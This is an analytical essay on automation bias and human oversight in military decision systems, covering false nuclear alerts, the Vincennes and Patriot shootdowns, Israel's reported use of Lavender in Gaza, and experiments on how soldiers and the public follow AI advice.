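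Precautions can also alarm the other side. After the false alert of November 1979, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their warning systems and put their own forces on alert, an unnamed defence official would not rule it out. Reversible steps therefore make delay less harmful but carry some risk of escalation.

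### AI in nuclear warning

Governments publish little about how much they already use AI to sort missile-warning data. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would support nuclear decisions but must never make them. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US defence act for fiscal year 2025 makes it policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for positive human action to carry out a president's decision.

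These commitments concern the launch decision more than the information behind it. In 1980 the officers recognized that an attack warning was false because they could compare the computer's figures with the sensor readings, and because NORAD could tell callers what the sensors showed. Software that merged satellite and radar data into a single assessment would prevent that comparison unless the separate readings stayed on the screen. Calling NORAD might not resolve the doubt if its staff could not explain how the software had reached its assessment. An AI system's mistake might also look more like a real attack than the stray twos did in 1980.

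## The Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns

In 1979 and 1980, officers checked the sensor readings and recognised that the missile warnings were false. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, also had correct readings on their consoles, but they acted on a mistaken belief and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing about 290 people. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile crews instead trusted a system that was wrong, and three coalition airmen died.

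### Seven minutes in the Strait of Hormuz

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The airliner's route led towards the ship, whose Aegis combat system tracked it by radar and queried its transponder, a device that replies with an identifying code. Aegis also kept tapes, so the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) could compare what the system had shown with what the crew remembered. Distances in the timeline are in nautical miles.

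| Time in Iran | Distance | Recorded altitude | On the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles | Just after take-off | An operator labels the aircraft unknown and presumed hostile |
| 10:20 | 34 miles | 6,160 feet | An operator reports a possible F-14 fighter |
| 10:21 | 29 miles | 7,000 feet | The captain plans to fire at 20 miles unless it turns away; an officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
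| 10:22 | 20 miles | About 10,000 feet | The captain decides to wait |
| 10:23 | 16 miles | 11,230 feet | Soon afterwards, an operator reports that the aircraft is descending, and the captain decides to fire |
| 10:24 | 10 miles | 12,950 feet | The ship launches two missiles, which hit the airliner at 13,500 feet |

The airliner climbed the whole way, but the ship's crew reported afterwards that it had been at 7,800 feet and descending, at 445 knots. The tapes showed a speed of about 380 knots. The Pentagon's first public account repeated the crew's errors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the aircraft had been diving and was outside its normal air corridor. Without the tapes, this account might have been accepted, since several crew members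 sincerely remembered a descent.

### Why the crew saw a diving fighter

The report that the airliner was an F-14 began when an operator's query panel once showed a military transponder code that Iranian F-14s used. He had aimed the query at the airport as the airliner took off, and it stayed aimed there as the aircraft moved away. Atmospheric conditions that day were carrying signals unusually far, so the reply probably came from a military aircraft still on the ground. Aegis linked the airliner only to its correct code, which was of a type that civilian aircraft use.

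A check of the flight schedule failed too. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* recounts that a sailor looked for the flight and reported there was none. The room was dark, the flight was late, and the airport and Dubai were in different time zones.

The ship then radioed warnings and got no answer, which the captain took as a sign of hostility. Silence was weak evidence, because an airliner's pilots would also not answer if they didn't realise the warnings were meant for them. Five of the nine warnings went out on a military distress frequency, and the inquiry found that US ships' wording did not make clear which aircraft they were addressing. The ship's crew also had reason from experience to expect a fighter. In the previous month, US ships in the region had challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military and only two were airliners.

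The reports of a descent are harder to explain. The operator who made them had a console showing a steady climb. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are certain of what is happening disregard data that don't fit. The officer advising the captain on air defence could have read the altitude on his own console, but passed on the reports without looking. He later said he had trusted people he knew to be reliable. The captain was watching the gunboats on large screens that could not show altitude.

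There may also have been a mix-up over track numbers. Aegis first assigned the airliner number 4474, then changed it to 4131. Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* claims that the captain asked about 4474 and was told it was descending, which was true of the distant US Navy jet that now had that number. The inquiry's timeline gives this some support. At 10:22 an operator briefly called up track 4474, which was then 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots, almost exactly the speed the crew reported for the airliner. But that aircraft was at 11,900 feet, so the mix-up does not explain the 7,800 feet that several people remembered.

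### The captain's wait at 20 miles

When the aircraft reached 20 miles, the captain's air-defence adviser asked to fire. The captain refused because the ship had detected no radar signals from a fighter. He waited about a minute and a half, but nobody used the time to recheck the evidence. He turned his attention back to the gunboats and a jammed gun, and the only new information he received about the aircraft's altitude was false.

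It would have taken seconds to check the altitude on the adviser's console twice and see that the aircraft was climbing. The captain of the USS Sides, another American ship 18 miles away, had judged the aircraft no threat. He had seen it at 11,000 feet and detected no fighter radar, and he doubted that an F-14 could do much harm to a ship. A call to him would have given the Vincennes an independent opinion.

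Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably did not settle the decision, since the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered. Crist's view fits the sequence of events better, because the captain had already held fire once while the aircraft was approaching and silent. But the aircraft was 10 miles closer when he fired, so he might have fired even without the report.

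The risk of waiting longer depended on what an attacker was carrying. Iran had Maverick missiles with a range of up to 13 miles, so an aircraft with those could already have fired. An F-14 with ordinary bombs would have had to come within 2 miles, about 75 seconds further on at the recorded speed. The ship also needed enough distance for its own missiles to work. The year before, an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, and under new rules captains did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. The inquiry found no culpable conduct. Crist sent the air-defence adviser a letter of censure for not checking what he passed on, but the defence secretary had it withdrawn.

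### Whether the crew distrusted the machine

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) describe the shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the identification. Crowe's description of the system does not support this account. He wrote that Aegis had never been "advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The code it recorded did not establish that the aircraft was civilian either, since Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civilian codes and air routes.

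Aegis therefore gave the crew no judgment to reject, but it did give them a correct altitude, which they failed to read. They also relied too heavily on another piece of equipment, the query panel that had shown the military code once. The inquiry concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had used the system's data alone, so relying more on the machine would probably have helped. But he needed the altitude on his screen more than general advice about trusting computers. Crowe recommended a display showing whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

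### The loss of the Tornado

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery watching for ballistic missiles detected a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait. The battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. It appeared to be coming straight at the Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both men aboard the Tornado.

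The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives several causes of the shootdown. The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered those in use worldwide, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The British board wanted tighter criteria based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder did not respond, most likely because of a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Patriot could also query a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, but this battery had not loaded it.

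The crew had little evidence apart from the computer's classification. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The system already used the lack of a transponder reply to classify a track as a missile, so the missing reply was not an independent check. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports the American finding that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement.

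Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. According to the Ministry of Defence, the computer would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed, without anyone having to look for new evidence. But if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting would have risked letting it hit the crew. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered general types of threat and gave them little practice in spotting false alarms.

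### How an order to get ready fired a missile

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They had the batteries put their launchers on standby, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). The batteries could stay in automatic mode, but they could not fire until a launcher returned to "ready". Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

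On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later blamed electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, which controlled several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the ballistic missile and instead detected a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

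The standby order blocked only the last step. The computer kept choosing targets and needed only a ready launcher, so ending the hold had the same effect as an order to fire. The director, who controlled when the hold ended, did not have a clear picture of what would follow because he either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. No one took the second look that commanders had wanted, because the procedure did not require anyone to examine the track before readying a launcher.

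More agreement between batteries would not necessarily have helped. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two batteries told the command centre they had detected an incoming missile. If the same interference had affected both, their agreement added little evidence that the missile was real. A better program for telling aircraft from missiles might not have helped either, since according to Hawley the computer was tracking a nonexistent missile, not mistaking the jet for one.

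The inquiries again disagreed about blame. According to the official summary, soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but it gave no details. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after the launch, when an operator can still abort the missile. Hawley thought this was unfair and a product of hindsight, because the crews had done what they were trained to do. White's father, a former combat pilot, also said he did not hold the young soldiers responsible, according to a Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database.

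### The Army's research on its own crews

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory how Patriot crews had reached this point. He described their work as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic, and he worried about their "absolute trust in automation". The researchers read documents from the inquiries, interviewed specialists and watched crews train.

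In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) traces the problem to decisions made years before the war. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but operators' training never covered this. The system's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 encouraged a culture of trusting it without question. Training consisted largely of what the Army's board of inquiry called "rote drills", and the Army often gave key posts to inexperienced people. The board concluded that crews with so little training should not have been operating such a lethal weapon.

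The change in the operators' job made this worse, because they had once controlled each engagement but now mostly supervised a computer. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, describe switching Patriot to automatic as "trading" control, in which the computer takes over completely from the person. This raises the question of when the person should take control back. An operator who has been watching quietly for hours may need most of the available minute just to understand what is happening.

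This research explains how the errors became likely, but it doesn't measure how strongly the crews were biased. Laboratory studies can compare what people do with and without an aid, but the Patriot researchers had two shootdowns and no comparison group. US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, and 9 of them hit real missiles, so a crew that always agreed with the computer would have been right in most of them. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also had almost no information besides the computer's classification. Better training might have made them doubt it, but could not have given them the missing radio links or codes.

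The Army later taught crews to question Patriot's classifications and increased oversight of decisions to fire. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not substantially lengthened training, and that similar errors still occurred in tests of new software when events departed from the script. He had warned about many of these problems in a 1992 paper. He thinks people are very poor at supervising a nearly autonomous system, and that an inadequately trained crew effectively makes the system fully automatic, whatever its formal mode.

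### Army and Navy practice

Kahn and colleagues at CSET compared how the Army used Patriot and the Navy used Aegis. The two systems offer similar modes, from manual identification to automatic firing that a person can stop. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Navy put more weight on human judgement, and had several qualified sailors work to identify a track even when Aegis was in an automatic mode.

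The comparison shows that the same level of automation can produce different habits. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the wrong target, so requiring approval was not enough to prevent the error. On the Vincennes, four people supported the report of a descent, but the inquiry could not establish that they had reached that conclusion separately, so having several people involved did not guarantee independent checks.

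The Navy's scepticism about its equipment did not always make it cautious about firing. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual that warned of faulty transponders and advised getting more aircraft to look at an unidentified contact. But if time was short and no correct reply came, sailors were to assume that the contact was an enemy. Under that rule, doubt about the equipment makes an attack more likely. The manual dates from three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it is only indirect evidence of what that crew had learned.

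### A hold that people can safely end

The 2003 standby order failed in ways that a designer could have prevented. Everyone involved in a hold needs to see what it blocks and what it leaves running, one person needs to be in charge of it, and ending it should not cause a weapon to fire.

| Part of the hold | On 2 April 2003 | A safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| State | Launchers were on standby while batteries stayed in automatic mode | The hold also switches the batteries to semi-automatic, and every console shows both settings |
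| Owner | The battalion director ended the hold without realising what mode the batteries were in | One named officer can see and control both settings |
| Way back to firing | Readying a launcher caused it to fire | Readying a launcher only prepares it, and firing needs a separate order |

With this arrangement, the director's order would only have prepared the launchers. He or a battery operator would still have had to approve the shot, and might have done so because the screen showed a missile. The hold therefore also needs a check, such as confirming that a radar at another site shows the same track. The captain of the Vincennes clearly controlled his own decision to wait, and his missiles did not fire automatically when he stopped waiting. His pause still failed because he had not told anyone to check the altitude.

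Hawley reports that the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more awareness and control of each engagement, and training them on confusing situations not described to them in advance. Crews could practise holds the same way. An exercise might include one false missile track and one real one, so that officers learn to end a hold without taking that as permission to fire.

### The danger of failing to fire

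During the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot failed to stop an Iraqi Scud missile that struck Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and caused casualties among US forces. Ding (2024) cites a government report that attributed the failure to a software problem. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that in 2003 Patriots destroyed nine Iraqi missiles and did not fire at six others because of where they were predicted to land. Holding fire carries little risk when a missile will fall in an empty area.

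A delay could have led to more deaths than it prevented, because it might have let through some of the nine ballistic missiles that Patriot shot down. Suppose that a delay would have prevented both friendly-fire losses, saving three people, and that each missile that got through would have killed ten people on average. The delay would then have saved lives overall only if it let through fewer than about 1 in 30 of the missiles. The figure of ten is invented, and a missile aimed at a crowded barracks could kill far more. Still, a five-second check may let through few enough missiles to save lives overall, even if a call to a distant headquarters would not.

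After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, stopped them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. It was clear that the hold was in force and who could lift it, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to obtain permission. Hawley writes that the hold effectively took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot. He accepts that highly automated firing is necessary against a large salvo, which could overwhelm operators who had to approve every launch. A command could allow automated firing at tracks that separate radars confirm and that are heading for troops or towns, but require approval to fire at a lone track near the routes of returning aircraft.

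## Lavender in Gaza and the experiments with soldiers

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and thought a missile was heading for them. Israeli intelligence officers choosing targets in Gaza in late 2023 were in no danger from the people they targeted. Some of them have said they still spent only seconds on many targets because their commanders wanted so many. Critics call such officers rubber stamps for a machine. Experiments with cadets and soldiers have found much less deference to AI than the officers' accounts suggest.

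### How Lavender reportedly worked

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. They described a program called Lavender that rated almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Lavender's developers had given it data on known militants, and it searched for other people with similar characteristics. Anyone rated above a cut-off became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets had 37,000 people, most of them thought to be junior members.

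The commander of Israel's intelligence Unit 8200 described this kind of system in a 2021 book, without naming Lavender. His examples of suspicious behavior include changing phones every few months and moving house often. These are poor clues during a war, when people flee their homes and lose or lend their phones. A system trained on data from calmer times could become less accurate as the fighting spread, for the same reason that recognition software fails on unfamiliar images.

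In earlier wars, an officer who wanted to target a person had to cross-check evidence that the person was a senior militant, then find out where they lived and when they were at home. About two weeks into this war, according to the officers, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90% were correct. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the system had picked someone. For suspected junior militants, the only identity check was to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups' military wings have no women. An officer whom the magazine calls B. said that each check took him 20 seconds and that he had "zero added value as a human".

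That check could catch an error only when the person flagged was female. B. said that most of the mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man. Lavender also flagged police officers, civil defence workers and people who shared a militant's name, and many of them would have been men too. The check would therefore have caught a smaller share of the errors than if the software had picked the wrong people at random, since about half of those would have been female.

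Reviewing all 37,000 people on the list would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 18,500 hours at half an hour each. A team of 20 officers working ten hours a day could finish the quick check in about a day, but would need three months for the longer one. One of the officers argued that only senior commanders were worth the time. This gives more review to targets of higher military value, although a civilian is just as much a civilian when the software mislabels them as a junior militant rather than a commander.

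A second system, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), recommends buildings as targets, rather than people. The Conversation cites reporting that it generates targets "almost automatically". According to an early analysis by RUSI, a British defence research institute, the military's official goal is a "complete match" between Gospel's recommendation and a human analyst's before any strike. A match is good evidence for the recommendation only if the analyst reaches a conclusion before seeing the software's, as participants did in the experiments on answering first. If the analyst starts from the recommendation, the two may match because of automation bias.

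### The Israeli military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject the officers' account. The IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database that organises existing intelligence, and Gospel as a tool that suggests objects for an analyst to examine. Under its procedures, a trained analyst identifies each target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Officers may not rely on either tool alone, however accurate it is. The IDF still held this position when it last updated the statement in October 2026.

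In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" and denied using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist. This is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, which +972 obtained on video. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said his unit ranks the results and sets the threshold for an attack. An investigation carried by the NZ Herald also describes Lavender as giving a percentage score. But the lecturer also said people made the final decisions, which supports the IDF's main point.

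The central dispute is about what happened after the software produced a name. The IDF cites rules that require analysts to investigate every recommendation. The officers say that the army waived this requirement for junior targets early in the war, so the written rules can't settle what happened in practice. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible, and argues that the tools could be a useful starting point if enough analysts then investigated every recommendation.

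Tal Mimran, an expert on law and military technology, told SIGNAL Media that he had taken part in deliberations after a system located a target, in which a team weighed the intelligence, the risks, the military benefit and the legality of an attack. His account and B.'s could both be true if teams fully reviewed some targets while other officers cleared suspected junior militants in bulk.

+972's sources also differ on the timing. The army reportedly approved automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Yet an officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. Another said that a few weeks later, once ground troops had entered Gaza, the tracking lists expanded to everyone Lavender had marked. The interviews are therefore better evidence that the practice existed than of how long it lasted or how many people it killed.

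In the same paper that discusses the Vincennes, Kahn and colleagues cite a later Washington Post investigation to argue that the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that nobody can fully verify the reports without access to the IDF's systems.

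### Lowering the cut-off to find more targets

B. said that on days without enough targets above the usual rating, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Commanders were shouting for more targets. When they lowered the threshold, the system started to bring up police officers and civil defence staff, although the evidence about these people and their ratings had not changed since the day before.

An average error rate can hide the effect of lowering the cut-off. Suppose that a high cut-off marks 20,000 people, 5% of them wrongly, and a lower one adds 17,000 more, 16% of them wrongly. The whole list of 37,000 then has about 3,700 errors, or 10%, well below the rate among the people added. The manual check of several hundred selections would also be weak evidence of accuracy at a later, lower cut-off. With a sample of 300, a result of 90% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, but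 it applies only to the cut-off in use when staff drew the sample.

The result also depends on what the reviewers counted as correct. According to +972, they checked whether people in the sample were affiliated with Hamas, whereas the targets were supposed to belong to its military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government and employed its police. One source said that Lavender's training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the reviewers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some of the software's errors as successes.

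The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) quotes a former British army officer with Israeli military connections who said that target officers accepted a probability of 80%. This is one man's second-hand account, but it can be consistent with the 90% figure. A list with a cut-off of 80% can be 90% right on average, since many people on it will have much higher ratings.

Under Chow's rule, a cut-off implies a value judgement. If a rating is a well-calibrated probability and nobody reviews the case, attacking at 90% makes sense only if a wrongful attack is at most nine times as bad as leaving a militant alone. At 80%, it can be at most four times as bad. A commander who lowers the cut-off from 90% to 80% therefore more than halves the relative weight given to killing the wrong person, perhaps without thinking of it that way.

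By the same reasoning, the threshold should be higher for junior militants than for commanders. In the worked example, losses of 100 for a wrongful engagement and 20 for a missed threat gave a threshold of 0.83 without referrals. If a junior militant is a tenth as dangerous, the loss from missing him is 2, and the threshold rises to 0.98. One of +972's sources called these people "garbage targets" because they mattered little in the fighting. The officers say these targets got the least review, even though attacking them required the most certainty by this calculation.

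Commanders also control more than how targets are identified. Two sources said that the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians along with each junior target, a limit that later fell and rose again. The IDF denies using such blanket limits and says it assesses each strike individually. In a hypothetical case where 100 strikes on homes include 10 aimed at the wrong man, and each strike kills three bystanders on average, 310 civilians die, including the 10 misidentified men. A perfect identity check would prevent the 10 mistaken strikes and save 40 of these people, but 270 would still die. This example illustrates the argument in an article from Georgia Tech (2026) that lax Israeli rules of engagement probably matter more to the civilian death toll than automation bias.

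Even a perfectly accurate system could increase the killing. The law of war doesn't require armies to attack every lawful target, and they have always left many alone because they lacked the time or the means to find them. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, compares a human process that finds 100 targets a year with software that finds 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. He fears that armies will show less restraint when targets are no longer scarce, and discusses stricter legal limits on AI-assisted strikes. His argument is theoretical, and he acknowledges that states might bomb as widely without the software. The officers' accounts suggest that wanting more attacks can also lead armies to add more targets. One officer said that he had added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

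### How the public responds to advice about aircraft

Researchers can test whether people defer to a targeting aid. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they saw a partly hidden aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and said whose it was. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers told them either that the adviser had been extensively tested or that it was still in testing, and decided at random whether its advice was right.

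Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they could. Horowitz and Kahn compared this rate with an index of participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. After adjusting for other factors, they estimate that people with the lowest scores changed their answer on the AI's advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with somewhat higher scores and fell to 16% at the top of the scale. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. However, the fall at the top depends on few people, since the average score was 0.23 out of 1 and only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

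Switching is also an imperfect sign of automation bias, because a person who changes a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. Many participants had good reason to want help, since they got 53% of the practice rounds right when guessing would have got 50%. People who got every practice round right later switched their answers on AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. It is sensible for someone who can't tell the aircraft apart to listen to an adviser that has supposedly passed extensive tests, but this doesn't justify a trained analyst following advice they can see is wrong.

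### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared their results with those of the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets changed their answers about 60% as often as that group. The paper's summary tables give switching rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, while its comparison of the different kinds of advice gives 6.5% and 11.6%, a similar ratio.

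To measure automation bias more directly, Kahn and colleagues used the easier rounds, in which a careful person could have worked out the right answer from the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right, making this error impossible. Counting only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). The students in the 1999 flight simulator followed 65% of wrong instructions, but they did not have to commit to an answer first.

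Kahn and colleagues found that the cadets showed about as much algorithm aversion as the public, rejecting correct advice in 44.4% of rounds compared with the public's 45.1%. The researchers conclude that both groups were much more likely to dismiss good advice than to accept bad advice.

This conclusion is doubtful, because the count of rejections seems to include people who already agreed with the AI. The cadets' results cover 516 rounds, and the AI should have been right in about half of them, or 258. The paper counts 229 of these as aversion. But cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, so they would have disagreed with correct advice in perhaps 60 rounds. Even if they had been guessing, they would have disagreed with it in only about 130. In most of the 229, the cadet had probably given the right answer from the start. The figures for automation bias don't have this problem, since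 a person has to change an answer to be counted.

Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to them. Members of the public switched at almost the same rate however well tested the adviser was said to be. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as good calibration. It was reasonable given what the cadets had been told, but the researchers had chosen right and wrong advice at random in both cases, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate. The reassuring description alone made cadets switch almost twice as often. The officers in Gaza had reportedly received a stronger reassurance, a check that found Lavender 90% right.

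The study can't show that military training caused the cadets' better results. The cadets were American volunteers, and the researchers surveyed them three years after the public, by which time chatbots had become common. More of the cadets were men, more had studied science or engineering, and they were much better at the task. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for sex, age, practice scores and AI background. In that comparison, though, AI background made no clear difference to how often people followed wrong advice. This weakens the case that teaching officers about AI will protect them from doing so, since the cadets' advantage must have come from something else.

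### Israeli soldiers and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, comes closer to the decisions made in Gaza. The researchers built a replica of a real AI-DSS for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the project's University of Haifa page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the plan was for some participants to assess intelligence from an AI and others from human analysts, to see whether people deferred more to the AI because it seemed objective.

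According to Shereshevsky, study participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than on information from an AI decision support system, especially if the strike was likely to harm many civilians. Giving participants more detailed information closed the gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, and they think that writers on law and ethics have too readily assumed that soldiers will defer to machines. Shereshevsky also warns against relying too much on one study.

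This is strong evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically trust a machine more than a colleague, but weaker evidence that they would catch a machine's mistakes. Suppose a human officer recommends a strike on the wrong house to 100 soldiers, and 80 approve it. Software recommends the same strike to another 100, and 70 approve it. The second group trusted the software less than the first trusted the officer, but most of them still approved a strike on the wrong house. To measure whether soldiers rely more on accurate recommendations than on inaccurate ones, an experiment needs recommendations that are known to be right or wrong.

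For the same reason, the caution about the AI-DSS may not have been a bias. It was algorithm aversion only if the software deserved as much trust as the human officers. A soldier who doesn't know how a system reached its conclusion, and who expects many civilian deaths if it is wrong, has good reason to hesitate.

The effect of the extra detail is also open to interpretation. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, "explainable AI" features led to more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations. But the studies that Romeo and Conti reviewed give reason to doubt the value of explanations. The detail helped if it made soldiers approve sound strikes and still refuse unsound ones, but if it raised approval of both, it made the machine more persuasive. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, the paper's tables show that people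 who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. This fits with B.'s statement to +972 that he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before.

### What the experiments leave out

| Study | Participants | When they saw the advice | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | After giving their own answer | How often people changed their answer |
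| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 members of the public | After giving their own answer | How often people followed wrong advice or failed to follow right advice |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | As part of the strike scenario | Approval of strikes based on human or machine intelligence |

The two aircraft studies made people answer before they saw the advice, which itself protects against automation bias. An officer working through Lavender's list saw the machine's conclusion first. The low rates of bias among cadets may therefore be partly due to answering first, and an armed force that dropped this step should not expect the same rates. Kahn and colleagues also point out that their test could not detect omission errors, because participants never had the chance to act on something the adviser had failed to mention.

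In the easier aircraft rounds, people could check the advice against the picture in front of them. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues give the example of a tool that would pick out weapons, camouflage or military vehicles in a camera feed. A soldier could also check that tool's output by looking at the feed. An officer can't check a name on a list by looking at it, so good results on visual tasks may not carry over to a system like Lavender.

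None of the participants made decisions with real consequences, and they knew that researchers would look at their answers. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, whereas B. said he reviewed dozens of targets every day. He said, "At first, we did checks to ensure that the machine didn't get confused," but officers stopped once they saw that it was usually right. Parasuraman and Manzey described this decline in checking. It takes time to develop, so a 12-minute survey is unlikely to reproduce it.

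Cadets are also early in their careers. Kahn and colleagues suggest repeating the test with non-commissioned officers, other branches of the armed forces and people in mid-career. The Israeli participants more closely resemble the people who approve real strikes, but even they had no commander demanding more targets and no colleagues who would notice if they fell behind.

### Orders, quotas and individual bias

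The reports from Gaza don't necessarily describe automation bias in the psychological sense, because +972's sources say officers were told to treat Lavender's decision about who was a militant essentially as an order. An officer who obeys may privately doubt the system, and might show algorithm aversion in an experiment that let him choose freely. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about procedures that instruct staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. When a procedure does this, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote it, and training operators to be more sceptical would do little good.

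Participants in the *Black Box Warfare* experiment were most reluctant to rely on the AI decision support system when they had little detail and expected many civilian casualties. Lavender's users reportedly worked under both conditions, since they did not have to look at the underlying intelligence and bombed people at home with their families. If the experiment is a good guide, these officers should have been unusually reluctant to approve the strikes, and something must have overcome that reluctance. The officers mention several possible causes: Lavender's reported 90% accuracy, the pressure for targets, the rules that allowed high civilian casualties, and their own grief and anger after 7 October.

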